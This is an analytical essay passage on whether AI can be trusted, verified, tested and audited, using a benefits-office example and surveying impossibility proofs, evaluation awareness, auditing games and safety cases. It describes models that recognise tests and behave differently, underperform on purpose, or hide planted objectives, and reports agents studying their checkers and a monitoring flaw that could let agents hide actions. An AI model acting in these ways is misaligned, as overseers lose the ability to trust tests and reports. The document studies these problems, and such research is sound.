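- Ferrario and colleagues say that people trust a system when they rely on it without continuing to monitor it. But people ride in lifts without monitoring them, and this still looks like reliance.
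- For Nickel, a doctor trusts a system by giving it some of her own discretion and expecting it to work as it ought to. The moral obligation to make it do so falls on its developers.
- Sutrop thinks that people who talk about trusting AI are really trusting those who develop and use it. Against this, developers can't always foresee what a system that learns will do.

Nickel's account fits the benefits office best, because it concerns the authority to make decisions as well as their accuracy. It also means that people still have obligations to the applicant. Joanna Bryson, whom Durán and Pozzi also discuss, fears that talk of trustworthy AI will help companies avoid such obligations by blaming their systems. If the office says it "trusted the software", it still hasn't explained why it gave the software the power to reject her application.

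### Groups that correct their members

People can't see one another's intentions either, yet they trust one another. The essay *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, hypothesizes that this trust rests on groups that notice when a member breaks a norm and push back. Guilt, shame and the fear of exclusion drive this correction, and much of it happens without anyone planning it or being able to state the rule.

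The essay cites experiments by Fehr and Gächter in which people spent money to punish those who hadn't cooperated, although they gained nothing material by it. Cooperation held when punishment was available and collapsed when it wasn't. The essay also cites research showing that one betrayal can outweigh a long record of honesty, whereas one failure does much less damage to a reputation for competence.

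On this account, an AI system has nothing to lose from being caught, and developers correct it from outside, by their own standards. The author also argues that most of the human mechanism has never been put into words, so training can't pass it on and nobody has a complete standard for checking whether a system has it. The author concludes that AI doesn't warrant trust at present, but not that it never could.

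The claim about training is doubtful for the same reason as the claim that no machine can learn uncodified judgment. A model might well predict which decisions would make caseworkers uneasy. The essay is more convincing that predicting disapproval differs from having to live with it, as a caseworker must when she turns hungry people away and faces her colleagues the next morning.

The hypothesis also allows that the surrounding group could put pressure on the system's supplier and its staff instead, since the supplier can lose a contract or its reputation and the staff can feel ashamed. This would work only if people held somebody responsible for the system's bad decisions.

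### Intentions and outcomes

Survey experiments give some idea of how people assign blame. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) gave 5,904 people in the United States written scenarios in which either a human or a machine acted. They randomly assigned participants to the human or machine version and otherwise kept the scenarios the same.

Participants judged machines mainly by how much harm they seemed to have done, and humans by both the harm and the intention. They tended to see human actions as either fully intended or not intended at all, and machine actions as somewhere in between. As a result, they excused humans more readily than machines for accidents, such as those involving a car. In scenarios about unfair hiring, admissions and promotions, they judged humans more harshly than machines but also gave them more credit for correcting a bias.

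The participants were all American and reacted to short descriptions. Hidalgo and colleagues say the pattern doesn't hold in every scenario, and that they are describing how people judge machines, not how they should.

If the pattern carries over to a benefits office, people would forgive a caseworker more readily than a program for losing the hospital letter. If a program refused one ethnic group more often, people might be less angry at it than at a prejudiced caseworker because they would see less ill will in it, although the applicants would lose just as much money. A manager who handed the refusals to a program would probably still be blamed, since Hidalgo and colleagues found that delegating work to AI tended to move responsibility up the chain of command.

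## Can faithfulness to human values be proved?

A manager who has to answer for a program's decisions may want stronger assurance than a good record, and mathematics seems to offer it. *Formal verification* means proving that a program meets a specification, an exact statement of what it must and must not do. Such a proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried.

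Suppose the office's specification is "refuse every form that arrives after the deadline, and no others". The one-line program refuses a form only if its arrival date is later than the deadline, which proves that it meets this specification for every possible pair of dates. It still refuses the late form from the woman who was in hospital.

The manager could write a better specification, such as "accept a late form if the applicant could not have applied in time". But a proof needs an exact meaning for "could not have applied in time". If he chooses "was in hospital on the day of the deadline", somebody can prove that the program accepts every late form from those applicants, but it will still refuse people who could not have applied in time for other reasons.

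Researchers call the task of correctly specifying what people want *outer alignment*, and the task of getting a system to meet that specification *inner alignment*. A proof can establish only inner alignment. The best-known impossibility results also concern inner alignment. They show that even someone with a perfect specification could not check every system against it.

### The halting argument

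Imagine a perfect checker. An engineer gives it the code of any program, and it always works out, correctly and in finite time, whether the program will ever do some forbidden thing, such as deleting an applicant's file. No such checker can exist, because it would solve the *halting problem*. This is the problem of telling, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve it. The argument has four steps:

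1. Take any program P and ask whether it ever stops.
2. Build an agent that runs P in a simulation, where nothing P does affects the outside world, and deletes the file if P stops.
3. This agent is unsafe if P stops and safe if P runs forever.
4. Give the agent's code to the checker. Its verdict on the agent reveals whether P stops.

Turing showed that no program can predict, for every program P, whether P stops. Suppose a program H could. Somebody could then write a program G that runs H on G's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about G.

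Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, credits the version with a harmful act to Alfonseca and colleagues and gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture. The conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. In the example, an agent checks these even numbers one by one and deletes the file if it finds an exception, so it is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Its code is a few readable lines, and there is no known exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, yet nobody can currently certify that the agent is safe.

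Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have it and others lack it. Even if someone defined "treats applicants compassionately" exactly, no algorithm could correctly determine for every program whether it does so.

However, the argument only rules out a single checker that is right about every program. People can still verify particular programs. If a program has no instruction for deleting files and no way to run new code, a reader can establish that it will never delete a file. A machine can also be powerful enough to run the Goldbach search and still behave predictably, as an office computer does when it prints letters. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* is therefore wrong to conclude from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that powerful enough AI models will behave unpredictably.

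### What a rulebook leaves out

Pérez-Acle's own theorem concerns a gatekeeper who decides from a program's code whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and every entry must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
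|---|---|---|
| Never do the forbidden act | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The gatekeeper can confirm that a program deletes a file by running it until it does, but no finite record of the program's behaviour can confirm that it never will. A finite record can neither confirm nor refute the rule that every request eventually gets an answer, because it covers only some of the requests, and somebody who is still waiting may yet get an answer.

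A longer rulebook would still omit some safe programs. For any rulebook that never permits an unsafe program, one can write a program that searches it for a certificate of that program's own safety and deletes the file if it finds one. The rulebook can't contain this certificate, because the program would then delete the file and be unsafe. The search therefore fails and the program deletes nothing, so the program is safe but has no certificate in the rulebook. This program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates.

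The theorem assumes that programs can express any computation and have unlimited time and memory, and that the rules concern only visible behaviour. If the office stops every program after a fixed number of steps, the gatekeeper can see what each one does by running it for that long. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A gatekeeper can also permit only programs of a kind it can verify, and reject some safe ones. The eBPF verifier, which admits extensions to the core of an operating system, works this way.

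Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch all the unsafe ones. The difficulty therefore comes mainly from programs designed to defeat the checker. This is reassuring about ordinary office software, but less so about agents that study how their checker works, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

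The paper is a preprint, posted without waiting for peer review, but its ingredients are classical and a reader can follow the main arguments by hand. The forbidden act in the paper is always a specified event, so a gatekeeper who wanted to forbid unfair refusals would first need somebody to say exactly which refusals are unfair.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

A verified system might change after the check. In a June preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers systems that can run any computation and rewrite their own code without restriction. He grants that people can, in principle, check any one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search. But no procedure can certify a safety property across all possible finite systems, or tell for every system whether it will stay safe after its next rewrite.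 The second result is again Rice's theorem, applied to the property of staying safe after a change.

The theorem makes the odd assumption that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe, which suits "always answer the applicant" better than "never harm the applicant". The proof probably doesn't need this assumption, since Rice's theorem only requires that the property depend on what a program does, not how its code is written, and that some programs have the property and others don't.

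The larger problem is Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety. A benefits system could rewrite its letters and priorities every night but send every payment through a small fixed program that it can't alter and that blocks anything above the legal maximum. One proof about the fixed program would cover the payments of every later version. The theorem rules out a general method for certifying systems that rewrite themselves without restriction, but engineers can restrict what a system rewrites.

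He also argues that any checker that finishes can inspect only part of a system's behaviour, so it can always miss a violation in the rest. This is true of a checker that only watches what the system does with chosen inputs, but a proof from the code can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as the proof about the one-line program covers every pair of dates.

Gumbau Mezquita says that if two classes of problem, P and PSPACE, are different, some checks on a fixed system must take roughly exponential time. This claim is also too strong, because the difference would only show that the time can't be limited to a fixed power of the problem's size, and many rates of growth lie between that and exponential.

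### How hard is it to check a neural network?

The halting argument doesn't apply to a simple neural network that takes an input of fixed length and does a fixed amount of calculation, because such a network always stops. Somebody could check it by trying every input, but an input of 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, has more than 10³⁰ possible values. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

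Cleverer methods analyse the network's structure. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once we specify which units are passing numbers on, the rest is simple algebra, but 30 units allow over a billion combinations. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm by running the network on the input that causes it, but no known method finds such inputs quickly in every case.

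Großmann cites a more discouraging result for transformers, the design behind most language models. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed in 2026 that verifying simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. He also cites a 2026 preprint in which Agarwal reports that checking whether an alignment property holds for all inputs is NP-hard for simple networks and impossible in general for systems that can run any program.

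These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to check. Katz and colleagues also built a method, Reluplex, that has shown promise on specific, limited problems.

That assessment of Reluplex comes from *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), which nevertheless claims that it is logically impossible to make AI safe through machine learning. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, but that making it safe would require examples covering every rule, and supplying those would require the list. But trained systems, such as those that recognise faces, generalise from incomplete examples, so the argument gives a reason to doubt a particular system but doesn't show that every system must be unsafe.

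Yao then offers five mathematical "pillars". The first is that safe systems take up zero volume among all possible systems, which Yao argues makes finding one like hitting an infinitely thin target. But a straight line has zero area and is still easy to draw. Likewise, a program that always gives the same harmless reply is perfectly safe by Yao's own definition, and it is easy to write. The second pillar is another worst-case hardness result. The fourth is that safety rules contain too much incompressible information for any feasible network to store, although Yao elsewhere calls safety "a highly compressible concept".

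The paper, also a preprint, describes a check of its core theorems with the proof-checking software Lean4 as "in progress". A successful check would show only that the theorems follow from their definitions. The definitions and the reasoning around them are the weaker part of the paper.

### Building systems to be checkable

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems. They conclude that engineers should instead build systems from components they have proved will halt and comply with the specification, combining them only in ways that preserve both properties. Engineers could still build infinitely many systems this way.

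In the simplest design, a model produces an output and a *judge function* returns "true" if the output is acceptable and "false" if it isn't. If the judge rejects the output, the system replaces it with one the judge is known to accept. For a benefits office, the replacement could be "refer this file to a caseworker". Nothing the judge rejects will reach the applicant, whatever the model has learned.

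Agents complicate this, because they call a model repeatedly and may never stop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. Another option is to make continuing ever less attractive:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that rises with the running time t. Once C(t) exceeds any possible reward, the agent would have done better to stop earlier. This works only if the agent really pursues U, whereas a counter outside the agent works whether or not it does.

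Knowing that a program always stops isn't enough to establish whether it is safe. For example, a program could receive an even number above 2, check whether it is the sum of two primes, and delete a file if it isn't. The program would stop on every input, but proving it safe on all of them would require proving Goldbach's conjecture. The neural networks that Melo and colleagues discuss avoid this problem because their inputs have a fixed length.

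Melo and colleagues published the paper in *Scientific Reports*. They describe it as restating established theorems and report no experiments. They also make clear that guaranteeing a system will stop makes its alignment possible to check, but doesn't make the system aligned.

The proposal takes the judge function as given. An office could quickly write a judge for "pay nobody more than the legal maximum", but a judge for "excuse people who could not have applied in time" would have to read letters and weigh circumstances. The office would probably train another model to do that, and the proof would then guarantee only that the system obeys a model nobody has verified.

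### A short test for shared values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) report a more encouraging result in *Value Alignment Verification*. They wanted a kind of "driver's test" that would establish from a few questions whether a machine shares a person's values. They assume that the person's reward function is already known, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour, and ask only whether the machine's reward function leads to decisions that are best according to the person's reward function.

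The main theorem assumes that the person's reward function is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable aspects of a situation. The machine's reward function is a weighted sum of the same features, possibly with different weights, and the machine is rational, meaning it always does what scores best by its own weights.

Suppose the manager of the benefits office cares about two features: how many weeks without income the office prevents, and how many hours of staff time it spends. He gives each week a weight of 2 and each hour a weight of −1. The machine's weights are a for weeks and b for hours. Doing nothing scores zero, so each of them favours an action if its score is above zero. Here are four actions that might come up on different files:

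| Possible action | Weeks prevented | Staff hours | Manager's score | The machine agrees if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the attached letter | 2 | 1 | +3 | 2a + b > 0 |
| Phone the hospital for proof | 2 | 3 | +1 | 2a + 3b > 0 |
| Visit the applicant at home | 1 | 3 | −1 | a + 3b < 0 |
| Review the whole file again | 1 | 8 | −6 | a + 8b < 0 |

The manager only has to ask about the phone call and the visit. If the machine would phone but not visit, b must be negative, and a must be between 1.5 and 3 times the size of b. The machine would therefore read the letter but not review the whole file.

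A machine with a = 5 and b = −2 passes because it makes the same decisions as the manager, although its weights differ from his. One with a = 1 and b = −1 fails because it wouldn't phone, and one with a = 4 and b = −1 fails because it would visit. Thousands more files would not make the test longer, because with two features the manager never needs more than two questions. If a new file involved a closer decision, he would ask about that one instead.

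Brown and colleagues prove that such certification is possible if the tester can ask for the machine's weights, its rewards for particular situations, its estimates of total future reward, or its preferences between courses of action. They also tested in a driving simulation an approximate version for people who can't state their reward function. With a simulated person, one perfectly accurate test used only six questions. A small trial with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72 per cent accurate.

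Rewards inferred from ordinary behaviour can go badly wrong in new environments. A further theorem shows that two test environments are enough to verify approximate alignment across an unlimited number of environments with the same possible states and the same human reward function. The theorem assumes that the tester can design both test environments and see everything the machine would do in them.

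Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. Suppose the machine has the manager's weights but also adds 3 points for any action that helps an applicant who is likely to complain. If the test questions involve only quiet applicants, the machine passes. It then visits people who are likely to complain, because visiting them scores 2 − 3 + 3 = 2, and leaves equally needy quiet people alone. The manager could have caught this by asking about complaints, but only if he had known that they affected the machine's scores.

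Agreeing on the features is a large part of translating human values into an algorithm, since it settles which considerations matter and leaves only their weights to check. Brown and colleagues reply that the features can be very complex, that a neural network can learn them, and that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain what a person wants and ask for help. This may narrow the gap, but a certificate would then depend on how well the learning and detection worked.

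Rationality is also a strong assumption for a language model that changes its moral advice when somebody rewords the question. The proof also assumes that the machine's answers are true, but a machine that detected the test and predicted the manager's answers could give those answers and then act on its own weights.

Testing a machine's actions instead of asking it about its values cannot give certainty either, if the tester assumes nothing about how it chooses. A machine that picks at random between a right and a wrong action will pass ten tests in a row about once in a thousand attempts. More tests make this less likely, but no finite number makes it impossible.

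### Neither solvable nor sufficient?

In a November 2026 preprint, Großmann combines many of these difficulties into a general case against treating alignment as a problem that can be solved once and for all. He claims that alignment is not well defined, that it cannot be solved where it is defined, and that solving it would not be enough.

On definition, he points out that AI systems may themselves change people's values, which already conflict and shift. People who deal for years with software that never extends a deadline, for example, may come to think that extending one is unfair. He also warns against concluding from a bad outcome that the system must have been misaligned, and wants people to define the target in advance. He prefers Gabriel's idea of choosing principles by a fair process to assuming a single set of values, but thinks the problem then becomes how to define a fair process.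 That is true, but courts and benefits offices already work with contested rules that change. Checking is still useful, but it should be repeated whenever the rules change.

Großmann calls alignment unsolvable only in the sense that nobody can generally guarantee it across open-ended conditions. He accepts that systems can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He also considers *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to produce numerical guarantees, and points out that these guarantees hold only if the specification and the model of the world are good enough.

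He also answers the objection that approximate alignment would be good enough. Rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times, and copying can spread them. The lack of a general guarantee therefore matters most for systems that can do great harm by failing once, and much less for one used by a benefits office whose applicants can appeal.

Großmann's claim about sufficiency is the most persuasive. Many institutions depend on the effort it takes to file something. Suppose every refused applicant has an AI assistant that honestly helps with an appeal. Each assistant does what its user wants and breaks no rule, but the office receives ten times as many appeals and everybody waits a year. Großmann admits that the experiments he cites on groups of AI agents don't show that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The appeals example doesn't depend on those experiments, and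 no proof about a single assistant would prevent the delay. The office would have to hire more staff, simplify its rules, or refuse fewer people.

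## How much could testing and auditing establish?

Nobody can prove that a system which reads letters and weighs excuses will treat applicants fairly, so a benefits office has to rely largely on tests. If the office tests the system on 300 late applications and finds nothing wrong with any of the decisions, the system could still plausibly fail on nearly one such application in a hundred.

### The rule of three

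If the system fails on each file with probability p, and the files are independent of one another, the chance of getting through n files without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n trials with no failures, the office can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence.

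| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a million would then take about 4.7 million trials. Somebody also has to check the decisions, and at ten minutes a file, three million files would take one caseworker about 300 years.

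The 95 per cent describes how often the method misleads people, not the chance that this particular system is safe. If a system fails on one file in a hundred, about one in twenty offices that each run 300 tests on it will see no failures.

A bound of one in 1,000 may be good enough for a benefits office, though not for a more dangerous system. Either way, the bound depends on assumptions that are hard to satisfy when decisions involve values.

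### Do the test files resemble the real ones?

The bound applies only to files like those in the test. Suppose the office tests 3,000 of last year's late applications, and 30 of them came from people who had been in hospital. With no failures, the bound is one in 1,000 for late applications as a whole, but only one in ten for hospital patients. The office could tighten the second bound by testing more hospital cases, but it can't add test cases for an excuse that nobody has thought of.

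The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand rewordings of one letter mostly test the system's response to one situation, so they shouldn't count as 3,000 trials.

Agents are harder to test because their work takes longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed in new ways when a limited group of employees used it. The company paused access and built new tests from these failures, which its pre-deployment tests had not captured. It found that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, and concluded that tests should match the mix and length of real tasks. A benefits agent that decides one test file well might behave differently on its four-hundredth file of the day, after two departments have failed to reply.

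### When the raters disagree

Somebody also has to recognise a failure when it happens. Suppose that two caseworkers who decide late applications separately agree on only 80 per cent of them. To begin with, assume that every file has a right answer, and that each caseworker misses it with the same probability e, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.8

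If caseworkers are right more often than not, e is about 0.11. If one caseworker checked 1,000 of the system's decisions, a perfect system would appear to fail on about 113, because the caseworker would be wrong about that many. A system that failed on 10 would appear to fail on about 120. Chance alone commonly moves such counts by 10 in either direction, so the office couldn't tell the two systems apart, let alone detect a failure rate of one in a million.

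Three caseworkers voting on each file would decide about 3.5 per cent of files wrongly, and a larger panel would make fewer errors, but only if their disagreements are independent mistakes. If they disagree because some of them think forgetfulness should be forgiven, a larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of how many caseworkers hold each view.

Agreement isn't enough either. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies two ideas from the social sciences to AI safety: reliability, which is how consistent a measurement is, and validity, which is how well it reflects what it is supposed to measure. The office could get perfect agreement by training every caseworker to refuse late forms. Their verdicts would be very reliable in this sense but useless for finding unfair refusals.

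The office can use the rule of three more safely for failures that people can check against a record, such as a misread date, an unopened letter or an invented document. Caseworkers who disagree about mercy should still agree on most of these.

### When the system recognises a test

Passing a test also means little if the system behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. Researchers therefore try to measure evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to act on that recognition, and measures only the ability.

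Researchers collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell the two kinds apart. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, such as whether the conversation seemed to arise naturally. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could work badly for another.

Each model's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models with private weights, the newest in each family scored highest.

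These models read finished records and were asked whether each one came from a test. Noticing a test in the middle of a task may be harder. Some of their success may also have come from irrelevant clues. Which model produced a real-use record explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores in one part of the study, and every judge tended to rate Claude's conversations as more like real use. Li and colleagues corrected for part of this effect.

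More recent models appear to be more aware that they are being tested. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent later on. Counting such signs may underestimate awareness, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Li and colleagues also cite models without written reasoning that mentioned being tested less than 1 per cent of the time but didn't obviously behave as though they were unaware of it.

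There is some direct evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Several research groups have found patterns in models' internal numbers that correspond to this awareness, and suppressing or strengthening those patterns changed how the models behaved on safety tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues in which this kind of intervention made a model act more as it would in real use. The same paper describes an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's output mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

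A model that detects a test might behave better because it expects somebody to check, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. It might also hide an ability by underperforming. So the office can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

Suppose the system recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well when it does. The office runs 3,000 tests without a failure and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 1,000. But only the 300 tests that the system did not recognise are evidence of how it handles real work, and they support a bound of one in 100. Even that bound is too low if those 300 tests were also the easiest.

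Before anyone relies on the system, the office can run it on today's real applications while caseworkers continue to make the decisions, then compare its output with theirs. Developers of more dangerous systems often can't do this. Because the applications are real, the files contain nothing artificial for the system to detect. Such a trial is harder to arrange for an agent that sends messages or payments, because the office would have to block its actions and the agent might notice.

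### Planting flaws for auditors to find

An audit is a more open search than a test because auditors look for problems nobody has specified. They may talk to the model, read its training data or examine its internal numbers. If they find nothing, the office needs to know how often such an audit would find a problem that was there. Researchers can measure this with an *auditing game*, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another group looks for it without knowing what it is.

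Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things users wouldn't want, and to conceal this aim. Of the four teams that investigated it, the three with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and didn't find it. With so few teams, the difference could partly reflect skill or luck, but being able to read the training data probably helped.

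Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested automated auditors on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They gave versions of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, excessive deference to users and secret loyalty to a country. They instilled each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This made 56 models, one for each combination.

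The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
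| Many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that had the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many answers that the agent began and the model had to finish | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, another automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal numbers meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a second model to write a variety of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than it had by chatting. Tools that read or changed an audited model's internals helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit, but made almost no difference with those that had learned their behaviour from conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes overlooked or misinterpreted good evidence that a tool had produced.

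The agent's success depended heavily on the flaw. By chatting alone, it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it found deference in 41 runs and the concern for animals in only 37. Deference would matter in the benefits office, where a system might adopt whatever view the caseworker seemed to hold. An office that relied on a single tool could easily miss that flaw.

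These success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a sound model, since all 56 had a planted behaviour. The office needs both rates to interpret an audit. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models have a serious hidden flaw, and an auditor detects 58 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 20 per cent of sound models, a figure chosen only for illustration. The auditor will flag 29 flawed models and 190 sound ones, so only about 13 per cent of its flags will be correct. Among the 781 models it passes, 21 will be flawed. A clean audit would therefore reduce the chance of a flaw from 5 per cent to 2.7 per cent, which is useful but well short of assurance.

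A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better, and people can follow up an agent's leads. But automated auditing also has problems outside the laboratory. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, wrote that the output of the AI agents that helped was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident in training, so success at finding them is only indirect evidence that an agent would find real ones.

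### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A *safety case* brings such evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people.

In the benefits office, the main claim might be that the system is acceptably safe for deciding late applications, as long as applicants can appeal. The office would divide this into smaller claims. It might use 3,000 clean tests to support the claim that the system reads dates and letters correctly, and pairs of altered files to support the claim that it responds to hardship rather than to moving prose. The office would also have to argue that the system behaves the same way on real files, perhaps with evidence from a trial in which caseworkers still made the decisions.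 A critic can then dispute a particular claim instead of the system in general.

Setting out the argument also exposes assumptions about how safeguards combine. Suppose the system wrongly refuses one application in 100, and a second program catches nine out of ten wrong refusals. If the two programs fail independently, only one application in 1,000 is wrongly refused without being corrected. But if both programs come from the same model, they may overlook the same letters, and the rate could remain close to one in 100. The office would need evidence about how often both programs fail on the same application.

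OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new behaviour as they become more capable.

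The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed practices. Developers would check training tasks for loopholes and avoid rewarding models that exploit them. They would also track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds for blocking. Automated graders would not see a model's chain of thought, so that training wouldn't teach the model to disguise it. Developers would attack their own containment systems to find weaknesses, keep records that agents can't alter, and monitor runs live, pausing them automatically when something looks dangerous.

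These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how companies and customers use a model afterwards. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also monitors its most advanced models in most settings.

A safety case of this kind could establish that a model is unlikely to escape or deceive its developers. The benefits office would need a separate safety case, because an honest, well-contained model can still give too little weight to a hospital stay.

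A company that writes a safety case has a reason to make it persuasive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has acknowledged this problem with his company's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

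### Outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting a permanent team of independent evaluators with "employee-like access", and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

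In a small trial between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. This access helped them find several weaknesses in the company's monitoring system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

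On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promised access, as each assessment required, to resources such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms differ:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may speak to |
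| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |

Critics have pointed out that the assessors have less access than employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that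 assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. This may be the most important gap in what the assessors will look for.

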